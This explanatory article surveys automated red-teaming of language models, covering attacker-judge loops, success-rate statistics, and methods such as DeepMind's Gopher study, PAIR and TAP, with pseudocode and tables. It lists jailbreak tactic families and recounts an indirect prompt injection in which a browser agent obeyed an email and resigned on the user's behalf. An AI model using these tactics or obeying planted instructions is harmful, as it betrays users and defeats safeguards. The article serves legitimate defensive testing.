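# Automated red-teaming: using attacker models to make AI systems break their policies

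## How an attacker model tests a target model

In automated red-teaming, one AI model tests another by searching for inputs that make it break its rules. The name comes from military and security exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy so that the defenders learn of their weak points before a real enemy does. At first, people red-teamed language models by hand, typing at a chatbot until it produced something its developer had forbidden. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind gave that work to a second language model, and later systems have mostly kept the same basic setup.

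A round begins with a specific thing the target system should not do, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or emailing a user's tax return to a stranger. The attacker model, a language model instructed or specially trained for the job, writes an input meant to make the target do it. The target, which may be a bare model or a whole product, replies or, if it can use tools, acts. A judge then decides whether the reply or action broke the rules. In many systems, the attacker receives the verdict, often with the target's reply, and writes another input. The round ends when an attempt succeeds or the allotted attempts run out. An input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid is called a jailbreak.

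The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), another language model with a rubric or, if the target is an agent, a few lines of code that check whether it sent the email. All of these make mistakes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that two judges disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable.

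The loop should also record each attempt, because developers need more than a score to fix the target. They need the text of the successful attacks and the target's replies, both to make repairs and to use the attacks in training. HackAgent, the open-source toolkit behind *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), runs an attacker against a target, scores the replies and logs every attempt.

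Attackers vary widely in how much freedom they have. For the 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, and an older Claude model played that user over many turns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker, trained at OpenAI, that has no such script. It works out its own tactics, tries them on the target and edits the ones that fail.

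### Why hand-written tests were not enough

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other services. CNN (2016) reported that users soon noticed Tay would repeat whatever they wanted if they first told it to "repeat after me". Microsoft took the bot down within 16 hours, after its racist and sexual posts had gone out to more than 50,000 followers. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

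Finding that hole took no skill. Microsoft's preparations had not included it, and any test that people write by hand covers only what its writers thought of. Paid testers find failures, but Perez and colleagues point out that they are expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. The number of possible attacks is also very large. One public collection, WildJailbreak, holds about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible attack instructions.

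A written list of attacks also becomes outdated. Developers train their models on the attacks they know, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set, so it learns to resist those attacks but remains vulnerable to an opponent who changes them. An attacker model can write new attacks for each new version of the target. However, an attacker that invents its strategies by trial and error tends to settle on a few kinds of attack that work, and much of the engineering in this field goes into preventing that. DeepMind's researchers offered their method as a complement to human testers, and the reasons for using both still hold.

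### Which rules the attacker tries to break

A target's policy is the set of rules it should follow, and those rules come from more than one source. The most familiar are the developer's content rules. OpenAI publishes its own, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor companies that build on the model can lift, from defaults, which they can. Help with making a bomb falls under a hard rule, but insults fall under a default, so a model that mocks a user at his request has not broken its policy.

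A careless tester can miss this difference and count permitted answers as successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the set's political category. A high success rate on such a set is therefore little evidence of how safe the target model is.

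Companies that deploy a model add business rules, such as how long after a purchase a customer can get a refund, which discounts exist, and whose account details the agent may read out. A response that breaks one of these rules often looks harmless. For example, a filter for dangerous content would not stop a polite message granting a refund that the rules forbid. To detect the violation, the judge must be given the company's rules and the facts of the case.

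OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a model receives by authority. The fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the instructions of the developer (the business or programmer who builds on the model), the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Quoted text and text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or the contents of a file, have no authority. The model should treat such text as information and ignore any instructions in it unless a message with authority says otherwise.

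An attack on this ordering is called a prompt injection. It is direct when a user's own message gets the model to override instructions that rank above the user's, and indirect when the instructions are in material that an agent reads on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an indirect injection that an attacker model found. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf. The agent's mistake was obeying a stranger's email, since no content rule forbids resignation letters.

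### Kinds of pressure, and what the attacker can see

Attackers have a fairly small stock of methods for getting past a refusal:

- Disguise and rewording change the surface of a request, by paraphrase, encoding or a switch of language, so that the target fails to recognise it.
- Role-play puts the request inside a story, or gives the target a character to play who would answer it.
- Persuasion supplies reasons, appeals or flattery in favour of an exception.
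- With false authority, the attacker poses as a doctor, an official, an administrator or the target's own developer.
- Gradual escalation begins with something innocent and moves a little further with each turn of the conversation.
- Splitting breaks a forbidden task into parts that look harmless one at a time, which the attacker puts together afterwards.
- Planted instructions wait in a web page, email or file for an agent to read them.

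One attack may use several families. For example, an attacker model may use false authority by claiming to be a doctor, and escalation by starting with general questions and working up to asking about a lethal dose.

An attacker's success depends partly on its access to the target. With black-box access, it can send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary customer can. With white-box access, it also has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate which changes to an input push the target towards a forbidden answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, also describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker has black-box access to the target but uses a second, surrogate model. The survey separates attacks that need a reply from the target at every step from those that need no replies and can be prepared in advance.

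Developers who test their own models can give the attacker more information than an outsider would get. Wallace and colleagues often let their attacker see log-likelihoods, which record how probable each fragment of the target's output was and can help distinguish a firm refusal from one that is close to failing. In the tests of the Atlas browser agent, the attacker received the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI wants this advantage because it hopes to find attacks before outsiders do. But a success rate measured inside a company doesn't predict how often outsiders will succeed, and a poor result for a black-box attacker is weak evidence about an attacker who has stolen the weights.

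### Attack success rate, and why the number of attempts matters

Attack success is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), a name that covers two quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that the judge counts as violations. The rate per goal is the share of goals for which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) writes the rate per goal as an average over goals, where a goal scores one if the judge counts any response to it as a violation and zero otherwise.

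Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The success rate per goal, meaning the share of goals with at least one success, is 80% if the successes are spread across 40 goals but 2% if they all fall on one.

The link between the two is simple when attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

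1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each of 100 independent attempts has the same 2% chance of success (p = 0.02, K = 100), the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. After 35 attempts, the chance of at least one success is already slightly above 50%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Those results can be compared with the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

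| Attempts | Formula, 2% per attempt | Formula, 4.7% per attempt | Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason for the gap at 100 attempts is that some attacks and goals are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 4% of attempts for half the goals and never for the rest. The average success rate is 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker will have achieved only about 49% of the goals. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an adaptive attacker, which revises its attack in response to the defence, may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Testers therefore need to run all 100 attempts, since they can't safely calculate the result from the success rate for one.

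A comparison of attacks can be worthless if it leaves out the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring attack was given 392 sampled responses per request, while the other was given one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. They then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the small open model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers highly random. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with about as many tries. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a good part of the jailbreak methods' success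 seems to have come from repeated tries rather than from the methods themselves.

Budgets can even reverse a ranking. On another open model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found an attack that rewrites requests 32 percentage points ahead of one that wraps them in layers of fiction. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses to work with and the fiction attack had one. When each could have at most five, rewriting fell 50 points behind. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

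A stricter count includes only attacks that keep working after the attacker has found them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) raises the requirement from one successful evaluation run to ten and notes that the success rate can drop sharply, because some attacks passed the first time only by luck. The right count depends on the harm. Even one complete answer about a nerve agent is too many, so the relevant figure is the success rate per goal, over as many attempts as a determined person would make. The owner of a shop's refund agent may care more about the rate per attempt, which better reflects how much dishonest customers would cost the shop in a day.

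### Where a finding goes

After a successful attack, developers can make repairs in four places. One is the target model's training. In adversarial training, developers add the attack to the training examples and reward the model for resisting it. OpenAI used this method to train a new version of its Atlas browser agent after its attacker model found a new class of prompt injections, and released that version to all users.

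Developers can also use a finding to update a safety classifier, a separate model that screens the target's inputs or outputs and blocks what the policy forbids. They can do this without retraining the target, which is a larger model. The simplest version of this filtering is a list of banned phrases, which Perez and colleagues include among their suggested repairs.

The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, is even quicker to change. Anthropic's testers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes agreed with users that self-harm relieves distress, so the company added language against this to claude.ai's system prompt before launch. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time with no system prompt and 94% of the time with the full claude.ai prompt, which contains more than the new language. A business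 that uses the model without such a prompt doesn't get this improvement. The prompt also slightly increased overrefusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows, from 0% to 0.34% of harmless requests across all topics. A company that deploys an agent can also change its tool permissions. An agent that has to ask the user before sending an email may still try to follow a planted instruction, but the user can stop the email.

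Developers can also reuse the attack as a regression test, running it on every new version to check that an old fault has not come back. OpenAI has a similar public suite, Model Spec Evals, which contains a few scenarios for as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, and uses it to compare successive models. Such a suite is easy to repeat. Its fixed questions make scores comparable across models, but they also mean that a model that passes may have learned to resist only the old wording of an attack.

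## DeepMind's 2022 experiment with one model questioning another

In early 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another and counted how often the answers were offensive. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had only learned to continue text from the internet and other sources. To turn it into a chatbot, DeepMind put a hand-written prompt in front of every conversation, but the prompt restrained it only weakly. In some replies the chatbot gave a political opinion after mentioning that its creators had told it to avoid them.

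The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The researchers saw an advantage in using the same model on both sides, because an attacker that has memorised someone's email address, for example, may generate questions about that person.

The classifier that judged the replies was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and a reply scored at 50% or higher counted as a success for the attacker. On conversations of the same kind, it was right about 85% of the time. The researchers noticed a bias when they used it to score the attacker's own questions. The human provocateur always spoke first in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rate odd-numbered turns as more likely to be offensive. Putting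 a "Hello" before each question, so that the question became the second turn, cut the share it flagged by a factor of 3.5. The success rates below are rates of flagged replies, and some of the flags are surely wrong.

### Four ways of writing the questions

In the simplest method, zero-shot generation, the researchers gave the attacker the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list. The prompt included no instruction to be provocative. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way, many of them small talk about jobs, families and hobbies. Even so, 18,444 of the 500,000 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

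The other methods build on those failures. Few-shot generation puts five of the zero-shot questions into the prompt as examples. The probability of drawing a question is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r near 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r near 0. Supervised learning trains the attacker further on the questions that got offensive replies, in a single pass so that it doesn't just memorise them. Reinforcement learning starts from that trained attacker, has it write new questions, and adjusts it to make high-reward questions more likely.

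The researchers compared 2,598 questions from each method with the same number of opening questions written by the paid provocateurs. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how closely each question's wording matches that of the most similar question in a sample of 1,000 others. A high score means the questions repeat one another. In the table, α is the strength of a penalty explained below.

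| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
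| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

The automated methods that succeeded more often also produced more repetition. The most cautious reinforcement learning run did about as well as the people on both success and repetition, while using far fewer insults.

The trade-off does not always hold. The researchers also tried an attacker 40 times smaller, and by making the few-shot sampling favour successful questions much more strongly, they raised its success rate from 5.4% to 13.4% while Self-BLEU barely changed (33.1 to 33.7). However, the share of its questions that were offensive rose from 7% to more than a third, and a chatbot being rude to a rude questioner is a less surprising finding than a chatbot being rude to a polite questioner.

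### Why the best attacker kept asking the same thing

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise. Leaving out the details of the training algorithm, the attacker's objective was

(1 − α) · E[R(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here x is a question and p is the attacker's probability distribution over questions. The reward R(x) is −log(1 − r), so it grows as the judge becomes more certain that the reply is offensive. Text without a question mark got a reward of −3. E[R(x)] is the average reward over the questions the attacker writes. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)), where p₀ is the attacker's distribution before reinforcement learning. It is zero if the attacker hasn't changed and rises as the attacker moves away from the ordinary questions it started with.

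Without the penalty, the objective is a weighted average of rewards, which is highest when all the weight is on the question with the highest reward. The ideal attacker would ask only the single most provocative question, because the hundredth copy gets the same reward as the first. The logarithm strengthens this incentive by adding a large bonus for near-certainty. A question that gets an offensive reply with probability 0.9 has a reward of 2.3, while one with probability 0.99 has a reward of 4.6.

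With the penalty, a little calculus gives the best distribution:

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(R(x)(1 − α)/α).

At the optimum, each question's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. At α = 0.4, this factor is 1,000 times larger for a question with r = 0.99 than for one that never offends. At α = 0.3, it is about 46,000 times larger. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but the formula helps to explain why such a small change in α raised Self-BLEU from 52 to 84.

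At α = 0.3, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". They were about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot tended to go along with the premise and talk about spying on people. This is mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats an attack that works instead of trying others. The fault was real, but the 42% success rate doesn't measure how many faults the chatbot had, because most of the test consisted of one question in different wordings.

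*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, as the attacker. The most successful version of the attacker drew offensive replies 69% of the time and was again the most repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 59, against 37 for zero-shot questions. Reinforcement learning helped much more when the attacker was already fairly successful, raising one supervised attacker's success rate from 42% to 69% but another's only from 3.7% to 4.2%. That fits the formula, which can only multiply the probability of questions the attacker was already somewhat likely to ask.

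### Other harms, and the repairs DeepMind proposed

Perez and colleagues also used the method to look for problems other than offensive language, by changing the attacker's prompt and the judge. They had the attacker write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, used a simple pattern-matching program as the judge, and found a phone number in 3,206 replies. Some of the numbers were real. The chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own, and in other cases a private person's. They also searched the replies to the original 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words copied from the training data and found them in 1,709 replies.

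The researchers then let the attacker and target talk for up to eight turns each. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a chatbot that had already given an offensive reply was more likely to give another. They advised ending offensive conversations as early as possible.

To find possible fixes, the researchers sorted the successful zero-shot questions into 100 groups with similar wording. Questions in one group asked the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, so one possible fix was to add examples of a speaker rejecting a question's premise to the chatbot's prompt or training data. The researchers also listed the phrases that appeared most often in offensive replies. One phrase led them to a joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, and DeepMind could delete it before training the next model. Of the 100 worst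 phrases, 37 never appeared in the human-written collection, which is decent evidence that the attacker found problems the paid testers had missed.

The researchers also proposed two fixes that involve retraining. One would lower the probability of the bad reply to each successful question, and the other would train attacker and target together so that each new fault is found and fixed in turn. They left both to future work, so the experiment shows that an attacker model can find faults but provides little evidence about how well the repairs hold. They also pointed out that outsiders could build the same attacker and would need only one success, though commercial services often limit how many queries a user can send.

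### OpenAI separates the goal from the attack

An attacker that has collapsed into repeating one attack is of limited use for repairs, because the target can learn only from that attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), addresses this by splitting the task into two steps. An ordinary language model first produces a long and varied list of goals, which is easy because the goals don't have to work as attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given.

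Each goal comes with its own test, a yes-or-no question such as whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. A language model answers the question, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes part of the reward. The full reward multiplies four terms:

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_difference × R_length.

The similarity term keeps the attacker's first attempt at a goal close to an example attack for that goal. The examples vary, so attacks that stay near them vary too. After the first attempt, the attacker is told whether it succeeded and has to try again, and from then on the difference term rewards it for departing from its earlier attempts. The length term discourages long attacks, because the researchers found that attackers could make their attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text. If the terms were added instead of multiplied, an attacker could neglect one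 and make up for it on the others.

Even when their goals varied, the attackers repeated the same styles, such as presenting quite different harms in the same satirical newspaper column. To measure style separately, the researchers converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the part that the goals could explain. The difference reward then compares only the remainder.

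The researchers trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, using requests from an existing collection of attempts to get unsafe answers. The table gives averages over ten attempts at each goal. Here a higher variety score means more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Replies flagged as unsafe | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
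| Plain reinforcement learning, as at DeepMind | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for repeating recent attacks ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal tests and similarity reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarding differences of style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new attackers succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were several times as varied. "Success" in this table means that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues measured how often the attacker achieved its assigned goal, the rate was 15% for the version with single attempts and only 3% for the versions with repeated attempts. The success reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, the goal's own test and the moderation classifier. An attacker could therefore earn much of the reward by eliciting any unsafe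 reply, and that is mostly what it learned to do. When the researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time, they found that the similarity term accounted for more of the variety than the goal tests did.

Their results on indirect prompt injection are more convincing, because success was measured only by the goal's own test. The attacker wrote instructions to be hidden in a web page, for instance to make the assistant include a particular link in its answer. It trained on web pages and was tested on the output of other tools. Untrained attackers succeeded 2% of the time, and the two versions with repeated attempts succeeded 42% and 35%. The researchers believed this was the first automated method for finding such injections. Finding them had not been possible with a single general classifier, since including a link is fine if the user asked for it.

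Results differed a lot between training runs, and the variety scores may be unreliable. The "curiosity" attacker's attacks scored four times as high on variety as those from plain reinforcement learning, but they looked fairly similar to the researchers who read them.

### Meta replaces the list of requests with written policies

Even a long list of goals has gaps. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) instead give the attacker a written policy that describes a whole class of forbidden answers, and let the attacker choose what to ask for. The team, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used the 14 policies of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. These policies range from violent crime to defamation and election misinformation.

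For each policy, an attacker model (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) wrote 20,000 prompts without human advice on tactics. The target, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times. A prompt counted as a success only if Llama Guard judged all five answers unsafe, which rules out most chance successes. The team counted a policy as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded. They measured diversity as the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts, and also scored how closely the prompts resembled real users' prompts.

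The team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one in each pair more likely. Each pair had a successful prompt as the better example and an unsuccessful one as the worse. To prevent collapse, the team repeatedly found the two most similar successful prompts in the training data and removed one. A common trick therefore carried little more weight than a rare one, whereas in DeepMind's set-up every repetition earned the full reward.

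| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success | Topics | Likeness to real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successes as they came | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained with near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus training to sound like real users | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The second and third rows still show a trade-off between success rate and number of topics, but it is now small, with a loss of four percentage points in success for nearly twice as many topics. The attacker in the last row does better than the untrained one on every measure.

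Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on only the nine policies that the untrained attacker had covered, which brought four of the other five over the threshold as well. With more than 3,000 training examples per policy, performance on the unseen policies fell again because the attacker relied too heavily on tactics that suited its training policies.

They also tested what happens after the target is repaired, which DeepMind had not done. They trained the target to refuse the attacks they had found, trained the attacker again on the repaired target, then repeated both steps. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen from 48% to 39%, and it still found 306 topics. The untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21% to 14%. The target was a small model and the repair was simple, so stronger defences may do better, but this evidence suggests that an attacker that can keep learning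 will still find many successful attacks after a model is trained to refuse known ones.

The method also did well on an older test with 200 fixed requests. The untrained version was allowed 30 prompts per request, and it succeeded at least once on 99.5% of the requests against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Hu and colleagues still relied on a classifier that already covered the policies. For many newer risks, no such classifier exists. Content filters can detect insults and bomb-making, but few would flag a coding assistant's recommendation of a software package that doesn't exist, which a criminal could then create and fill with malware. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tried to build an attacker that needs only a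 plain description of the goal.

A large language model reads the description and writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request for it, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combining the examples with the disguises gives thousands of instructions for the attacker. The attacker, a model with 8 billion parameters, receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack. OpenAI's researchers had used an attacker without safety training because they feared a safety-trained one would refuse the task, but NVIDIA's attacker learned to attack despite ordinary safety training.

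The training goals were mostly types of abusive language, such as insults, threats and slurs. On new prompts for those goals, training raised the success rate from 34% to 85%. The held-out goals were mostly about code, including malware and non-existent packages, and for these the researchers used separate detection programs that were not used in training. On the held-out goals, the selected attacker improved from 21% to 29%, and another version, trained against a different target, reached 38%. Some skill at attacking therefore carried over from abusive language to code, but the improvement was much smaller than on the training goals.

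Part of the shortfall comes from how success was measured. For some held-out goals the success rate was zero because the large model, when it elaborated the description, changed the goal into something the detector didn't check for. The malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code. In an earlier experiment that used this detector and had malware as the only goal, the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which earned the reward without producing anything dangerous. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained on many goals at once, each with its own questions, they saw little of this, and the attacks became more elaborate.

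Even with many goals, successful attacks from the trained models were still slightly less varied than those from the untrained one. The researchers then added a reward for differing from the untrained model's attacks. In one configuration, this improved both variety and success on unseen goals. In another, which had performed best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The researchers had enough computing power for only one run of each, so it isn't clear whether the reward itself or just its weight caused the collapse. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead seeks variety by training the attacker against many defenders.

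## PAIR and TAP, attackers that rewrite a request after each refusal

An attacker model can also improve without training, by reading the target's refusals and trying again. The best-known method of this kind is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). Its attacker is an ordinary language model given written instructions, a forbidden request that it must get the target to answer, and a record of its failed attempts.

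### How PAIR works

PAIR uses the basic loop of attacker, target and judge. After each failure, the attacker receives its own prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score. It then writes a new prompt, along with a short note on what went wrong and what to change. The target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so it can't detect repeated attempts at the same request.

```
for each of 30 conversations, in parallel:
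    history = empty
    repeat up to 3 times:
        prompt = attacker(goal, history)
        reply  = target(prompt)
        score  = judge(prompt, reply)
        if score means success: return prompt
        add (prompt, reply, score) to history
return failure
```

This allows at most 90 queries per request. The researchers preferred many short conversations to a few long ones because most successes came on the first or second attempt. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck in a loop.

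The attacker's instructions came in three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play worked best by far. Against the open model Vicuna, it produced 82 jailbreaks alone, and the three versions together produced 88. With Mixtral, another open model, as the attacker, 88% of requests succeeded against Vicuna. With GPT-3.5, only 69% did, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to write attacks. Removing the example attacks from the instructions cut Mixtral's success rate from 93% to 76%, and removing the note on what to change cut it to 87%. The second drop may be due to chance, since the full method scored 93% in this test but 88% in the main one.

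### TAP adds branches and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found that PAIR wasted many of its queries. Its conversations all start from the same empty history, so many of the first prompts used nearly the same strategy. Most of the attacker's prompts had also drifted off topic, meaning that they no longer asked for the forbidden information. A target may answer such a prompt, but the answer is useless to the attacker. An off-topic prompt in the history also made the next prompt more likely to be off topic.

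Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has the attacker write several prompts at each step and filters them in two rounds. It drops off-topic prompts before they reach the target, then keeps only the prompts whose replies scored highest. A second language model, the evaluator, judges whether prompts are on topic and scores the replies from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak.

```
leaves = [the original request, with an empty history]
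repeat up to 10 times:
    candidates = 4 new prompts from the history of each leaf
    remove candidates that are off topic            (first pruning)
    for each remaining candidate:
        reply = target(candidate)
        score = judge(goal, reply)
        if score = 10: return candidate
        add (candidate, reply, score) to its history
    leaves = the 10 highest-scoring candidates      (second pruning)
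return failure
```

The following run is invented, and smaller than a real one. The attacker writes three prompts per leaf, and the program keeps two.

| Round | New prompts | Off topic | Scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B | A: 1, C: 3 | A, C |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3, C1, C2, C3 | A2, C3 | A1: 1, A3: 2, C1: 6, C2: 4 | C1, C2 |
| 3 | Three from C1, three from C2 | One from C2 | First from C1: 5, second from C1: 10 | Search ends |

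Prompt A got a flat refusal and prompt C a partial answer. The program kept both after the first round, but by the second round both of C's remaining descendants had outscored A's, so it dropped A's line. The attacker wrote 15 prompts, but only eight reached the target. A PAIR conversation that began with A would have used all its attempts on A and its revisions.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested each addition by removing it and running TAP on GPT-4 Turbo. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching it succeeded on 48%, even with 40 runs per request to make up for the smaller search. Without the off-topic check it succeeded on 72% with an average of 55.4 queries. The success rate fell because off-topic prompts could fill the ten places and push out useful ones.

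### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues tried PAIR on 100 forbidden requests, with Meta's classifier Llama Guard as the judge. It succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It largely failed against Llama 2 (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%). Successful searches took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target.

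Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then checked the replies themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The average number of queries per request, including failed searches, is in brackets.

| Target | PAIR, GPT-4's verdict | TAP, GPT-4's verdict | PAIR, human verdict | TAP, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% (15) | 98% (12) | 82% | 84% |
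| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60) | 4% (66) | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% (38) | 76% (23) | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 60% (40) | 90% (29) | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47) | 84% (23) | 58% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40) | 94% (16) | 62% | 88% |
| PaLM 2 | 86% (28) | 98% (16) | 62% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 81% (11) | 96% (12) | 62% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55) | 60% (116) | 22% | 42% |

TAP outperforms PAIR by an average of about 20 percentage points when GPT-4 judges the results and 13 when the human judges do.

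These figures are out of date. Anthropic has retired Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1, and Google has retired PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Vicuna and Llama 2 are still available for download, but few developers would choose them for a new product.

The methods outlasted these targets because they need only black-box access. Anyone with a customer account could run them, so keeping a model's weights secret was no protection. PAIR cost about three cents per success against Vicuna, and TAP cost under $3 per request. When Mehrotra and colleagues used Llama Guard to block unsafe replies from GPT-4, TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84%.

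The attacks are also in plain language, so developers can read them and see which excuse worked. Many work on more than one model. Of PAIR's successful prompts against GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% on Claude Instant. Google later used TAP against newer Gemini models. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP by giving the attacker different identities.

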